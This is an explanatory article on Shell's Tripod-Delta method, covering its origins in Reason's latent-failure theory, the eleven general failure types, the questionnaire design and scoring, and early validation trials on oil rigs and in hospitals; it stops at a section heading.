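# Tripod-Delta: Shell's attempt to measure the organizational causes of accidents before accidents happen

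## Why Shell paid psychologists to study the causes of accidents

Tripod-Delta is a questionnaire method for measuring how much the way an organization is run exposes its people to accidents. Psychologists at Leiden University in the Netherlands and the University of Manchester in England developed it for the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, starting in the late 1980s. Employees answer factual questions about their daily work, and their answers are used to score the organization on eleven kinds of weakness, such as poor design and poor maintenance. Managers can then fix the worst weaknesses before they contribute to an accident. A companion method, Tripod Beta, starts from an accident that has already happened and traces it back to the same eleven kinds of weakness.

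When the work began, most efforts to prevent industrial accidents focused on the worker closest to the harm. The psychologists thought this worker's mistake usually followed a long series of other people's decisions, and that a company would prevent more accidents by correcting the results of those decisions.

### Unsafe acts, latent failures and barriers

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. Patrick Hudson, one of the Leiden psychologists on the Shell project, laid out the causes as a tree in *The Human Factor* (Hudson, 2014). The assistant bosun was asleep, the chief officer left the car deck, and the master assumed that the ship was ready for sea. Further back in the tree, management had no system for checking the doors, and nothing on the ship indicated that they were open. Reason (1990), in *The contribution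 of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, wrote that the crew was also overworked and too small, and that management pressed it hard to keep to the docking schedule at Dover.

Leaving port with the doors open was an unsafe act, or active failure, which is an error or rule violation by someone at the work site that directly helps to cause an accident. The thin crewing and missing checks were latent failures, weaknesses that exist in an organization long before the accident and make unsafe acts or failed barriers more likely. A barrier (Reason's own word was "defence") is anything meant to stop a hazard from doing harm. A warning light for the doors would have been a barrier. A precondition is the circumstance or state of mind that connects a latent failure to an unsafe act. On the Herald, the preconditions were probably tiredness and haste.

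James Reason, the Manchester psychologist on the project, held that latent failures come mostly from people far from the scene, such as designers, senior executives, regulators and maintenance staff. Operators inherit the defects, and their usual part, in Reason's words, is "adding the final garnish to a lethal brew" (quoted in Dekker's *Pure Reason*).

According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall first drew Reason's picture of an accident on a napkin in a pub one evening in 1987. Wreathall sketched a row of overlapping planes, and Reason put holes in them. In the version Reason published in 1990, the planes stand for the parts of any productive organization: senior decision makers, line managers, preconditions, the work itself and, last, the barriers. A hole is a weakness in that layer. Most unsafe acts do no damage because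 a later layer stops them. An accident needs a path through holes in every layer at once, which is very rare in a well-protected plant. A simplified drawing from 2000 showed the planes as slices of cheese, and the picture became famous as the Swiss cheese model. Critics later called it too static and too linear.

Reason took his numbers from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. The Institute classed 52% of these as human performance problems, but Reason calculated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. The rest of the human share lay mainly in deficient procedures, poor training and poor planning. The 8% figure is open to question because it matches the share of causes that the Institute attributed to failure to follow procedures, so it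 depends on counting other problems, such as an operator's lack of knowledge, as the organization's failings. The data do support the weaker claim that investigators who look for causes beyond the control room find many.

### What Shell already had, and what it lacked

Shell already had a safety programme, called Enhanced Safety Management. Its managers had concluded in 1984 that safety needed a more structured approach, and in 1985 they set out the principles that became the programme. Collinge (1992), writing from inside the company in *Auditing Reduces Accidents by Eliminating Unsafe Practices*, described how managers were to intervene in safety visibly and in person, and to treat it like production or cost. The programme focused on behaviour because Shell had analysed its accident reports and attributed more than 80% of injury accidents to human behaviour.

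Its main tool was unsafe act auditing. A manager or supervisor picked a small part of the plant, stood back for a few moments to watch people work, and then talked with them about what could be safer. The auditor wrote nothing down until after the conversation, because taking notes while watching bred distrust. The auditor was expected to follow up on whatever the workers raised, and normally to keep discipline out of the audit.

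Shell's 80% is compatible with Reason's 8% because Shell counted accidents in which somebody behaved unsafely, while Reason counted causes, and a single accident has several. Careless acts can contribute to nearly every accident and still make up a small share of the causes.

Collinge credited the programme with "immediate and substantial improvements". Shell's main measure was lost-time injury frequency, the number of injuries that keep someone off work per fixed number of hours worked. By Collinge's account this had improved steadily for 25 years, so some of the later fall would presumably have come without the programme. Jop Groeneweg (2011), in *Human factors*, was less favourable. He wrote that Shell first tried the chemical company DuPont's method of formulating principles, which did not work because Shell's activities were too varied. This seems to be the same programme, as Collinge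 also described a set of principles and quoted a former DuPont safety consultant with approval. Both men had a stake in the matter, since Collinge worked for Shell and Groeneweg belonged to the Leiden team that developed the alternative.

Even if injuries had really fallen, Shell would still have had trouble measuring safety. Injury counts record harm only after it has happened, and they depend heavily on chance, because the same unsafe act may injure someone one day and nobody for the rest of the year. Reason thought this also tended to make managers favor production when it competed with safety for resources, because money spent on production brings quick and fairly certain results, whereas feedback on safety is intermittent, mostly negative and often deceptive.

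Accident counts are least reliable as a guide to the risk of the worst accidents. Safety managers had long relied on a pyramid that goes back to the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich in 1931, with a few grave accidents at the top and very many trivial ones below. Groeneweg and van Dijk (2011), in *Is de slingerbeweging te ver doorgeslagen*, give a version from the petrochemical industry in which each death corresponds to 30 lost-time accidents, 300 accidents, 3,000 near misses and 300,000 unsafe acts. If small and large accidents differ only by luck, reducing the unsafe acts and minor accidents should also reduce the grave ones. Collinge used the same reasoning, but with an iceberg instead of a pyramid. But Groeneweg and van Dijk report that minor and lost-time injuries fell enormously over the years while disasters with many deaths did not, and that figures from oil and gas producers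 even pointed to an increase. They conclude that separate mechanisms produce personal injuries and disasters. "Separate" may be too strong, given how few disasters there are to count, but a company could not safely judge its risk of an explosion from its record of minor injuries.

### How the research began

According to Groeneweg, a Shell managing director named Van Engelshoven judged the safety record of the exploration and production business "totally unacceptable" in 1986. *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) adds that he was objecting to the number of deaths, and that he challenged a manager, Koos Visser, to reduce it. Visser had come across the work of Willem Albert Wagenaar, a psychologist at Leiden.

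Wagenaar studied how people make decisions. When he took up the Leiden chair in 1982, he gave his inaugural lecture on the 1807 explosion of a gunpowder ship in the city, which killed hundreds. He argued that it was probably a mistake to blame only the captain, who had lit a cooking fire on board, and ignore the many other people whose decisions had played a part. Wagenaar and Groeneweg then went through 100 accidents at sea. Human error was the main factor in 28%, but they found some human element even where the main factor was technical.

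This work led to the idea of the "impossible accident". The causes of a typical accident combine in a way that nobody involved could have foreseen, so to them the accident is, in effect, impossible. They can recognize their mistakes only afterwards. If that is right, urging workers to take more care will achieve little, since they cannot avoid an outcome they cannot imagine. Wagenaar thought it wiser to look for what had led them to make the mistakes.

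Reason had meanwhile reached a similar position by comparing latent failures to "resident pathogens", which a body carries without symptoms until stress or some other outside factor triggers an illness. In his view, every organization has some latent failures, and the more it has, the more likely it is that something will eventually trigger a few of them. People high in the organization have the most opportunity to create them. Nobody can foresee all the triggers, but someone with access to the system and knowledge of it can look for latent failures in advance, much as a doctor checks the blood pressure of a patient who feels well.

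Shell gave a research grant to the universities of Leiden and Manchester. Larouzee and Le Coze write that the company contracted Wagenaar, who then invited Reason. Hudson and Groeneweg joined them, and Groeneweg did the fieldwork for a doctoral thesis. The project's working title was "From Jungle to Board Room". Swuste and colleagues trace the name Tripod to a three-legged dog in Gabon that was put down because it was wrongly thought to have rabies.

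The sources give different dates for the beginning of the work. Groeneweg's account starts in 1986, Hudson says the research programme started at the beginning of 1987, and Swuste and colleagues place the early development of the model in "1987/1988". These may well be dates for different steps: the complaint in 1986, funded research from early 1987 and a worked-out model by 1988. Groeneweg gave the earliest date and also co-wrote the source that gives the latest, which supports this reading.

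The Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform in July 1988, came too late to have prompted the project on any of these dates. Hudson nevertheless lists it among the events that the team wanted to understand and prevent, along with the Herald, the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger the same year. Hudson also recalls that major accidents were always the main concern and personal injuries secondary, although Shell's original complaint was about deaths in its operations generally. The Piper Alpha disaster did make companies more receptive to the theory that the psychologists had already developed. The official inquiry found that fragmented and inconsistent safety management had failed to cope with the platform's complexity, and Swuste and colleagues judge that companies made safety management a subject in its own right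 only after the disaster.

### Types and tokens

Managers still could not tell from the theory where to start. Hudson helped by borrowing philosophers' distinction between a type and its tokens, and Reason credited him with being the first to apply it to accidents. The word "the" is one type, and each printed "the" on a page is a token. Similarly, deficient training is one type of weakness, which can appear as ignorance of the system in one crew, a poor sense of danger in another and time pressure in a third.

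Each of these preconditions can produce an almost unlimited variety of unsafe acts. Some are predictable, such as not wearing a safety helmet, and a company can campaign against them. Most are unforeseeable, and a few are bizarre. Reason called the habit of preventing the last unsafe act from happening again "tokenism", because the next accident will probably involve a different one. Fixing an underlying type of failure could, at least in principle, prevent a whole class of unsafe acts. The researchers settled on eleven such types, which they named general failure types.

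However, poor training can lead to many preconditions, and any one precondition, such as time pressure, can also come from poor scheduling, bad procedures or faulty maintenance. An investigator therefore cannot tell from a single unsafe act which type of failure lay behind it. Managers also can do little about preconditions directly. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Hazard Analysis* (2011) treats states of mind such as haste or sadness as a "black box" that no company can effectively control, and recommends changing the working environment that gives rise to them. It rates this as costly but more effective in the long run than five other ways of getting people to behave safely, including instruction, rewards and punishments, and motivation campaigns. The ratings are only high, medium or low, and are best read as the Leiden group's considered opinion.

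### Three feedback loops

The Tripod model has three main parts: latent failures, unsafe acts and accidents. Latent failures create preconditions that lead to unsafe acts, and an unsafe act leads to an accident when it meets a hazard and the barriers fail. A company can collect information on all three and send it back to decision-makers. Reason cited Swedish research that found that a good safety information system was the second-best feature for distinguishing safe companies from unsafe ones, after top managers' concern for safety.

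Hudson's diagram shows three of these feedback loops. (Reason's 1990 paper has four, two of them for latent failures.) One loop carries reports of injuries and damage from accidents. Nearly every company has this loop, but Reason regarded it as the minimum and thought it provided too little information too late.

Shell's auditing programme provided the loop from unsafe acts. This loop gives far more data and does not require an injury. But it records tokens, and according to Reason the results usually circulate only among lower supervisors, who have little power over crewing or budgets. People also behave differently when a manager is watching. Collinge advised auditors to look out for workers who put on their gloves or goggles as the observer came in.

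Shell lacked the feedback loop from latent failures. This loop can work without an accident or an unsafe act, because the weaknesses it reports are present on an ordinary working day. Anyone who had asked the right questions aboard the Herald a month before it sank could have learned that nobody had to confirm that the doors were shut. The information also concerns things that managers decide, such as crewing, schedules and equipment, so the people who receive it can act on it.

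In 1990 Reason wrote that such loops were rarely in place. He also warned that the idea of resident pathogens would fail if investigators could identify them only after a particular accident. He compared it to an older theory that certain individuals are accident-prone, which collapsed when researchers found that the people with the most accidents kept changing from one period to the next. To avoid the same failure, he wrote, researchers had to find a general set of indicators and demonstrate a clear connection between them and accidents across many kinds of system.

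## How Tripod-Delta turns daily facts into a risk profile

The general set of indicators that Reason had called for took the form of a questionnaire. *TRIPOD DELTA* (Hudson et al., 1994), an article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, describes it as a safety "health check" for an organization. The article explains how to build a database of questions, make checklists from it and use the answers to plan repairs. "Delta" is short for "diagnostic evaluation tool for accident prevention".

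An indicator is a question about a checkable fact of daily work. The answer counts for or against the organization on one general failure type. For example, employees may be asked whether they went to a meeting in the past three months that turned out to be cancelled. A "yes" counts against the organization's communication, but the ILO Encyclopaedia explains that it does not necessarily mean danger. Managers should worry only if enough other answers about communication are also unfavorable.

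### The eleven general failure types

The definitions in this table combine those in the ILO Encyclopaedia and in Cambon, Guarnieri and Groeneweg's *Towards a new tool for measuring Safety Management Systems performance* (2006). The oil-field examples are invented.

| General failure type | What is wrong | Oil-field example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Tools, materials or equipment are missing, unsuitable or in poor condition | A crew uses a wrench of the wrong size because the right one is broken |
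| Design | The layout of a plant or the form of a tool invites errors | Two valves with opposite functions sit side by side and have identical handles |
| Maintenance management | The company plans or carries out maintenance and repairs badly | Nobody has scheduled the replacement of worn pump seals |
| Procedures | Written instructions are unclear, impractical or unavailable | Two manuals give different pressures for testing the same pipe |
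| Error-enforcing conditions | The circumstances of the work make mistakes more likely | A fitter has to read gauges in poor light at the end of a double shift |
| Housekeeping | People do not keep the workplace clean and tidy | Spilled drilling mud and loose hoses cover a walkway |
| Incompatible goals | Staff must choose between the best way of working and another goal, such as output or cost | A supervisor postpones a repair to keep a well producing |
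| Organization | The company's structure or management leaves work poorly controlled | The operator and a contractor each believe that the other is in charge of lifting |
| Communication | Information does not reach the people who need it | The night shift does not hear that a pump is out of service |
| Training | Staff lack the skill or experience for their tasks | A new crane driver has never practised lifting loads from a moving ship |
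| Defences | People, equipment and surroundings have poor protection once something goes wrong | Workers cannot hear the gas alarm above the machinery |

The types later became known as "basic risk factors". According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the name changed because the abbreviation GFT already had a meaning in waste disposal in the Netherlands.

According to Cambon and colleagues, the list came from brainstorming, audit reports and studies of accident scenarios, and extensive field studies have shown the types to be valid for all industrial applications. This is a large claim for a list with such origins, and Groeneweg, one of Cambon's two co-authors, had helped to develop the method. A later study of operating rooms in two Dutch hospitals suggests that the list depends on the kind of work. Van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues (2012) describe the study's questionnaire in *Patient safety in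 the operating room*. It also has eleven types, but only six closely match Shell's: training, communication, maintenance, design, procedures and material resources (the counterpart of hardware). The other five include staffing, teamwork and situational awareness. The questionnaire leaves out housekeeping and incompatible goals. Since Hudson was on the hospital team too, the difference probably does not come from a rival theory. It seems best to treat the eleven types as a practical list of places to look.

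The boundaries between the types are also partly a matter of convenience. The ILO Encyclopaedia acknowledges that maintenance management is not strictly a separate type, because bad maintenance is a combination of failings that the other types already cover. The developers kept it because maintenance plays a part in so many accidents and most companies have a separate maintenance function, which makes it clear who should receive a poor score.

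The ILO Encyclopaedia limits the general failure type "error-enforcing conditions" to the quality of the working environment, but Cambon and colleagues also include personal factors such as boredom, stress and complacency. Elsewhere in Tripod theory, states of mind are preconditions, which general failure types help to produce. Counting stress as a general failure type as well would put a cause and its effect in the same score, which the narrower definition avoids.

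Defences differ from the other ten types because they matter at a later stage. The ILO Encyclopaedia distinguishes between an "operational disturbance" and its consequences. On a platform, the disturbance might be a gas leak and the consequence an explosion. Any of the other ten types can make a leak more likely, while a failed defence, such as a broken gas detector, can allow a leak to become an explosion. Cambon and colleagues therefore count ten "prevention" factors and one "mitigation" factor.

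The ILO Encyclopaedia advises managers to concentrate on the ten. This makes sense because a single weakness, such as poor training, can lead to many different disturbances, and no company can put a reliable barrier behind every one. The Encyclopaedia's own reason is that last-line barriers are largely outside managers' control, which is harder to accept because managers decide whether to buy gas detectors and how often to test them.

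### Questions about checkable facts

Before writing a questionnaire, the developers collect indicators from staff who know the work. An experienced driller can list small signs of a badly run drill floor that an outside psychologist usually would not know. In his 2014 slides, Hudson divides indicators into negative ones, which show that the organization has failed to meet a standard, and positive ones, which show that it has met one. The absence of a positive indicator counts in the same way as the presence of a negative one.

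The developers turn each indicator into a yes-or-no question for employees, usually about a fixed recent period. The ILO Encyclopaedia prints 20 such questions for communication. Employees say, for instance, whether the telephone directory gave wrong or insufficient information in the past four weeks, and whether more than a fifth of the information they received in that time was labelled "urgent". Other questions are about learning of a changed procedure more than a month after it took effect, or being asked to discuss something that turned out to be already decided. Employees of more than 250 organizations in Western Europe had answered these questions. The list is only a demonstration, with questions general enough for at least 80% of industries. A real survey would use questions suited to the particular industry.

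Few of these questions mention safety, which fits the developers' view that safety is part of doing a job properly. An organization that cannot get a telephone number right may also fail to pass on a warning. This is a plausible inference, though its strength presumably varies a good deal between questions.

The main alternative was to ask employees for their opinions, such as whether their procedures are good. Opinions depend partly on temperament and experience. A loyal or easily satisfied employee may approve of procedures that a more critical colleague would reject, and a crew that has never seen good procedures may be content with bad ones. Temperament has less effect on the answer when employees are asked whether they have worked with conflicting instructions in the past four weeks. A colleague or an auditor can also check that answer, and a "yes" identifies a problem to fix.

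However, the answers to factual questions depend on who gives them. Employees forget things, and they have different jobs. A manager who attends 30 meetings a month is more likely to run into a cancelled one than a welder who attends two, even if both work for the same well-run company. Facts about daily work may also miss what matters most. For example, employees may know that their supervisors quietly discourage bad news without being able to name a checkable event that shows it.

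The developers did not limit the questions strictly to facts. Cambon and colleagues quote one from the database that reads "Are the management's statements in line with their actions?" The answer is a judgement, though it probably draws on things the employee has seen. The communication list also includes a question that calls for judgement, about whether a procedure was difficult to read.

A shortened version for hospitals replaced the yes/no answers with five degrees of agreement. Van Schoten, Baines and colleagues (2014), in *The ecometric properties of a measurement instrument for prospective risk analysis*, found that its scores varied mostly between individual employees and little between departments. This could happen if the scores mainly reflected personal opinion, but also if the departments really were alike. A fair test would give the same employees both yes/no and degree-of-agreement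 questions.

Somebody also has to decide which answer to each question is the good one. Under the answer key in the ILO Encyclopaedia, an organization gets a point for having no suggestion box, and another if managers from the office spent less than four hours on their last site visit. There may be reasons for this (perhaps people who can speak freely to their boss do not need a box), but they are not obvious. The organization also gets a point if parts of the workplace are so noisy that people have difficulty understanding each other, which is presumably a misprint.

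### Drawing and answering a questionnaire

A full questionnaire has 20 questions for each of the eleven types, or 220 in all. The selection from the database is "pseudo-random", meaning that questions are selected at random within certain rules. The questions must cover every aspect of a type. Hardware can fail because equipment is absent or defective, for example, so the list must include questions about both. All lists must also be equally difficult, which the developers can arrange because they know how often organizations give the good answer to each question.

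Successive checklists also have no questions in common, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. This makes coaching harder, though the Encyclopaedia does not give that as the reason. With a fixed list, a manager who remembered last year's questions could correct the telephone directory, cancel fewer meetings and get a better score for communication without improving much else.

How well this works depends on the size of the database. The ILO Encyclopaedia mentions "a few hundred questions", while Cambon and colleagues give about 1,500 for 2006. Two full questionnaires without overlap need 440 questions. A database of a few hundred would barely have been large enough for that, and questions would have had to repeat by about the third round. With 1,500, a company could go through six rounds without repeating a question. The real number of rounds would be smaller, since not every question suits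 every industry.

Changing the questions does not stop a manager from simply telling employees to give the good answer, which is usually easy to guess. Anonymity offers some protection, because the manager cannot find out who disobeyed. Employees also have to give reasons for their answers. For example, those who report working with an outdated procedure must say which procedure and in what conditions they had to use it. The ILO Encyclopaedia says this should make the answers more reliable, and the details give managers information they can act on.

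Anonymity and detail can conflict. On a rig with only one crane driver, a detailed complaint about a crane procedure is not anonymous. Employees with the most specific knowledge may therefore have the most reason to be vague, especially in small crews.

### Scoring against other organizations

The scoring starts with a simple count. An employee earns one point for each good answer, and the score for a type is

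score = (good answers ÷ questions answered "yes" or "no") × 100.

The score leaves out answers of "not applicable" and "don't know". If an employee answers 16 of the 20 communication questions with yes or no, and 12 of these answers are good, the score is 75%. Excluding the other answers is fair to employees whose work does not involve some of the questions, but "don't know" can be informative. One of the communication questions is whether the minutes of the last three safety meetings went to management, and if hardly anybody knows, this suggests a communication problem.

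The ILO Encyclopaedia recommends having several people answer and averaging their scores across the organization or comparable departments. The organization's average must then be compared with other organizations' averages, because some questions are much easier to answer well than others. The final score for each type is a percentile within the same industry in a particular region. A score of 70 means the organization is among the best 30% of comparable organizations. A score of 100 means only that it is the best in the group, and it might still be poor.

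A change of a few answers shifts an organization's percentile score much more in the middle of the range than near the top. In the ILO Encyclopaedia's table for communication, which dates from May 1995, 8 good answers out of 20 correspond to the 22nd percentile, 10 to the 50th and 12 to the 69th, so four more good answers move an organization past almost half the industry. Going from 16 good answers to 18 raises it only from the 97th percentile to the 99th. When a manager sees a score fall from 69 to 50, the drop may reflect a change in only two answers.

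Hudson's slides seem to use another scale. They present the results as a failure state profile, a bar chart with one bar for each general failure type. The vertical axis is a "failure score" with lines at −1 and +1. The slides do not give the unit, but it could plausibly be the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If so, bars between the lines are within the normal range for comparable organizations, and a bar above +1 indicates an unusually weak area.

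In an invented example, the staff of an oil platform answer 20 questions on each failure type and give an average of 9 bad answers for procedures, 8 for hardware and 6 for training. To standardize each score, subtract the average for a reference group of similar platforms and divide by the group's standard deviation. If the group's average for procedures is 5 and its standard deviation is 2, the platform's standardized score is (9 − 5) ÷ 2 = 2.

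| Type | Bad answers | Reference group mean | Standard deviation | Standardized score | Rank by raw count | Rank against the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 9 | 5 | 2 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Training | 6 | 4 | 2 | +1 | 3 | 2 |

Procedures are the worst area both on the raw counts and against the reference group. Training is second worst against the reference group, because 6 bad answers on training are more than usual for this kind of platform, while 8 on hardware are normal. A manager who looked only at the raw counts would rank hardware second and might decide to spend money on new tools. If scores in the group follow a normal distribution, the platform is worse than about 98% of the others on procedures, 84% on training and 50% on hardware. On the ILO Encyclopaedia's scale, where high scores are good, it would score about 2 on procedures,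 16 on training and 50 on hardware.

Whether training should come before hardware depends on why the group does badly on hardware. The hardware questions may be stricter, in which case the standardized ranking corrects a distortion. But all the platforms may also have worn-out equipment. If so, the 8 bad answers reflect a real danger that the comparison hides because every platform shares it. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to read the answers and the reasons employees gave for them, not just the scores.

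The number of people who respond also matters a great deal in this example. If every platform were equally good and each questionnaire came from one person with a 25% chance of a bad answer to each question, the number of bad answers would average 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 from luck alone, which is nearly the whole spread in the example. Averaging over 25 people whose answers varied independently would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.4. If everyone received the same list of questions, however, averaging would not remove any luck in how the questions were chosen.

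In the ILO Encyclopaedia's table, about 71% of the scores for communication lie between 31% and 70%. If all organizations had been equally good, with an even chance of a good answer to each of the 20 questions, about 92% would have fallen in that range. The real scores were more spread out than chance alone would produce. Some of the extra spread may come from differences between the people who answered, especially where few did.

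### What equal weights hide

Each question counts for one point, whatever it is about. On the communication list, receiving tools that nobody ordered counts as much as working with procedures that contain conflicting information, although the conflicting procedures seem far more likely to get someone hurt.

Suppose two platforms each have 9 bad answers on procedures. On one, the manuals are badly printed, hard to find and full of old telephone numbers. The other has several of the same minor problems, but its instructions for isolating a pressurized pipe also leave out a step. Their bars for procedures are equally high, although most engineers would want to stop work on the second platform until someone had corrected the instructions.

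Equal weights can also combine problems that need different solutions. A platform may do badly on hardware because it has too few tools or because its tools are defective. The bar for hardware is the same in both cases, although the first problem calls for buying tools and the second perhaps for better storage or inspection.

Still, equal weights are a reasonable choice if bad answers are only symptoms of how a company is run. Nobody knows exactly how much a cancelled meeting or an outdated manual adds to the risk of an accident. To estimate separate weights for 1,500 questions, the developers would have needed answers collected before a great many accidents. Experts could have assigned the weights, but this would have brought back the personal judgements that the factual questions were meant to reduce. With 20 questions per type, an error in any one question also has a limited effect.

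The argument works less well for defects that are dangerous in themselves as well as symptoms of poor management, such as a broken gas alarm. A company using Tripod-Delta needs a way to pick out answers that reveal such defects and act on them at once, whatever the platform's overall score on defences. Comparing bars also requires caution, because scores of +1 on housekeeping and on procedures are equally unusual but not necessarily equally dangerous.

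### From profile to repair plan

The ILO Encyclopaedia compares two organizations to show how to read a profile. Organization 1 does very well on housekeeping, hardware and defences, but it is below the industry average on procedures, incompatible goals and error-enforcing conditions. Organization 2 is exactly average on everything. According to the Tripod model, Organization 2 is safer because it has no major weakness that would lead people into error, although a visitor would probably prefer Organization 1, which is tidy and well equipped and has all its safety devices in place.

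This conclusion comes from the theory, not from the two organizations' accident records. It assumes that good equipment and defences cannot make up for poor procedures and conflicting goals, which may be true in only some workplaces. Only evidence from real sites, such as Shell's platforms and drilling rigs, can show whether bad profiles go with more accidents.

A company with limited resources should give priority to the types on which it scores below average. The ILO Encyclopaedia warns against taking resources from the types with good scores, since those resources are probably what keeps the scores high. Hudson's slides suggest building improvement plans on "what goes well to fix what doesn't". For example, a platform with excellent training and poor procedures might have its instructors and trainees try out each new procedure before it goes into use.

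In one example of such a choice, van Beuzekom and colleagues measured the eleven types in the operating department of one university hospital and used the operating department of another for comparison. Employees rated statements on a four-point scale, with higher scores for better conditions. The first hospital scored lowest on communication (2.43), material resources (2.59) and training (2.67). The other hospital scored 2.61, 2.57 and 2.82 on the same types.

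Like hardware in the invented example, material resources were the second-worst area on the hospital's own scores but no worse than in the other hospital. A team using only the comparison would have left them alone. Van Beuzekom and colleagues also asked the employees what worried them about patient safety, and most of the problems they named concerned training, material resources and staffing. The team chose these three and left out communication, even though it had the lowest score and was significantly worse than in the other hospital. One reason was to involve the staff as much as possible.

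The repair plan turned the broad types into specific tasks. For material resources, the hospital inventoried and standardized its equipment and supplies for anaesthesia and surgery, and produced manuals with a uniform design. For training, all operating room staff learned to use the equipment. For staffing, the plan included monthly meetings, more say in decisions and personal coaches for trainees, to persuade nurses to stay.

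A year and a half after the first survey, the hospital's staff reported significantly fewer problems with material resources and staffing than the comparison group, and they thought incidents happened less often. Technical factors also contributed less to the incidents staff reported. Material resources improved even though the hospital had not been worse than its counterpart in that area, which is an argument against relying on comparisons alone. But the evidence is limited because the study covered only two hospitals. The first hospital also held a safety symposium and introduced a new system for reporting incidents, so the improvement may not have come only from work on the chosen types.

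The plan also shows how to repair a type instead of a single fault. Suppose a nurse had reported that the controls on one pump were confusing. A label would have quickly helped with that pump, but standardizing the equipment deals with that complaint and many others that nobody has made yet. This advantage is greatest when many faults have a common origin. If a platform's poor score on hardware comes from ten unrelated defects, there may be nothing more general to fix, and a programme to "improve hardware" could take a year while the defects remain.

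In practice a company needs to do both, and it can start with the reasons employees gave for their answers. Managers can have the individual faults corrected immediately, then look for what they have in common. If five crews report outdated procedures, someone can replace the five documents this week and find out later why nobody withdrew the old versions. The next questionnaire provides a check because it asks about different facts, so a company that has corrected only the reported faults should gain little. If the score for procedures still improves clearly, and enough people have answered, the company has probably improved how it writes and updates its procedures.

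## Tests on Shell's platforms and drilling rigs

In early trials, the developers tested their method in a desert drilling operation and on gas platforms in the North Sea. Gordon (1998) summarizes both trials as an outsider in *The contribution of human factors to accidents in the offshore oil industry*. Gordon was a psychologist at the University of Aberdeen, and seven oil companies helped pay for Gordon's research.

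### Early trials

The desert trial began with specialists rating their own rig on each general failure type. They included the toolpusher, who manages the drilling crew, and the drilling supervisor, who usually represents the oil company on the rig. The researchers developed a checklist from these ratings and sent it to six rigs. Training came out as the main problem, while defences and hardware seemed to matter least.

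Toolpushers named incompatible goals and error-enforcing conditions as the next most serious problems, while drilling supervisors named organization and procedures. Rig staff thought communication on the rigs was good, but office staff thought it was poor.

Such disagreements raise doubts about reliability, which is how far a score reflects stable differences between the things measured rather than chance or individual opinion. If a rig's worst score after training depends on who fills in the form, part of the profile describes that person. But both groups may have reported correctly on what they saw. A toolpusher, who normally works for a drilling contractor, probably feels the pressure to drill faster more directly than the oil company's supervisor does. Averaging the two groups' scores would then hide useful information. If the rig crew rates communication as good and the office staff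 rate it as poor, the real problem may be the gap between them, but the average would be "fair", which neither group believes.

The trial showed that crews could use a checklist to tell their stronger areas from their weaker ones. Gordon reports no comparison with the rigs' accident records, so the trial as reported does not establish predictive validity, meaning how well a score forecasts accidents. Scores would also have to differ between rigs to forecast which rig was most likely to have an accident. If all six rigs were equally weak on training, Shell would learn something useful about desert drilling, but not which rig was most at risk.

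Hudson, Groeneweg, Reason, Wagenaar and two co-authors presented the North Sea study at a conference in The Hague in November 1991. The title of their paper ended with "Validity of Failure State Profiles", but Gordon cites it only to show that a company can audit latent failures before any incident occurs. In 1992 Wagenaar published the profiles of two production platforms side by side, with ten of the general failure types, all but defences, rated on a five-step scale from very good to very poor. He also wrote that, according to analyses of accident data, poor profiles and accidents were highly correlated.

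Reason had said that researchers must demonstrate this kind of connection. Two platforms can only illustrate it, because the one with the worse profile would also have the worse accident record about half the time by luck alone. A correlation across many sites would be much stronger evidence, if employees had answered the questions before the accidents. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt may remember more faults, so a survey taken afterward could match the accident record even if it couldn't predict accidents.

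The type of work could also produce a correlation between profiles and accidents. A platform in the middle of a construction project probably has more accidents than one that is only producing gas, and also more missing tools and cancelled meetings. Its profile might then correctly show that it is the more dangerous platform, but fixing the weaknesses shown in the profile would not necessarily prevent many accidents.

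Some later publications explained how to use the method but did not test it further. *TRIPOD DELTA: Safety Performance Redefined*, a 1998 paper for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, illustrates how managers can control the conditions that lead people to make errors, according to its abstract. Gordon's main criticism was that the method covers a limited number of latent failures, so a company that follows it rigidly may miss others.

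### Comparing profiles with investigations

Groeneweg compared Tripod-Delta profiles with the causes that accident investigators had found. If a platform's profile is accurate and shows poor scores on procedures and maintenance, these should be common causes of its accidents. Even a site with few accidents can provide evidence if they were investigated closely, because each accident has several causes. Ten accidents might provide 50 causes to compare with the profile.

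A profile can match a site's accidents without capturing anything specific to that site. Deficient procedures probably contribute to accidents at most sites, and many sites may score poorly on them. One company's profile could then resemble the accident causes at a different company. It would be more convincing to show that platform A's profile matches the accidents on A better than those on platform B.

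The investigators also should not see the profile beforehand, because anyone who knows that a platform scored badly on training is likely to look for training failures and find some. If they have to sort every cause into one of the eleven types, the comparison cannot reveal a type missing from the list, which was Gordon's concern.

In *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) compared a survey with an investigation they had taken no part in. The survey measured safety culture, not general failure types, but it drew partly on Hudson's surveys and on Hearts and Minds, another safety programme that came out of the research Shell sponsored. In 2013, 31 of the 76 members of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron completed it. For each of 28 items, they chose which of five descriptions best fitted their workplace. A few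 weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

The survey had rated the squadron as very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in dealing with rule-breaking. The accident investigators named both as causes of the accident. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that if the survey predicted anything, it predicted the opposite of what it had found. That is a lot to conclude from one accident, especially as the researchers decided which survey item matched each of the investigators' findings. The survey also contained some warning, since on one item 32% of respondents chose a description in which people broke rules for operational advantage.

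Still, the case shows that a workforce can regard something as a strength that an investigator later calls a weakness. Many in the squadron thought crews could be trusted to break rules for safety reasons. The investigators found that the helicopter's crew had departed from the standard radio calls. Tripod-Delta's factual questions might do better here, but the developers would need to show that such questions forecast accidents better.

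### Four rigs in the Netherlands

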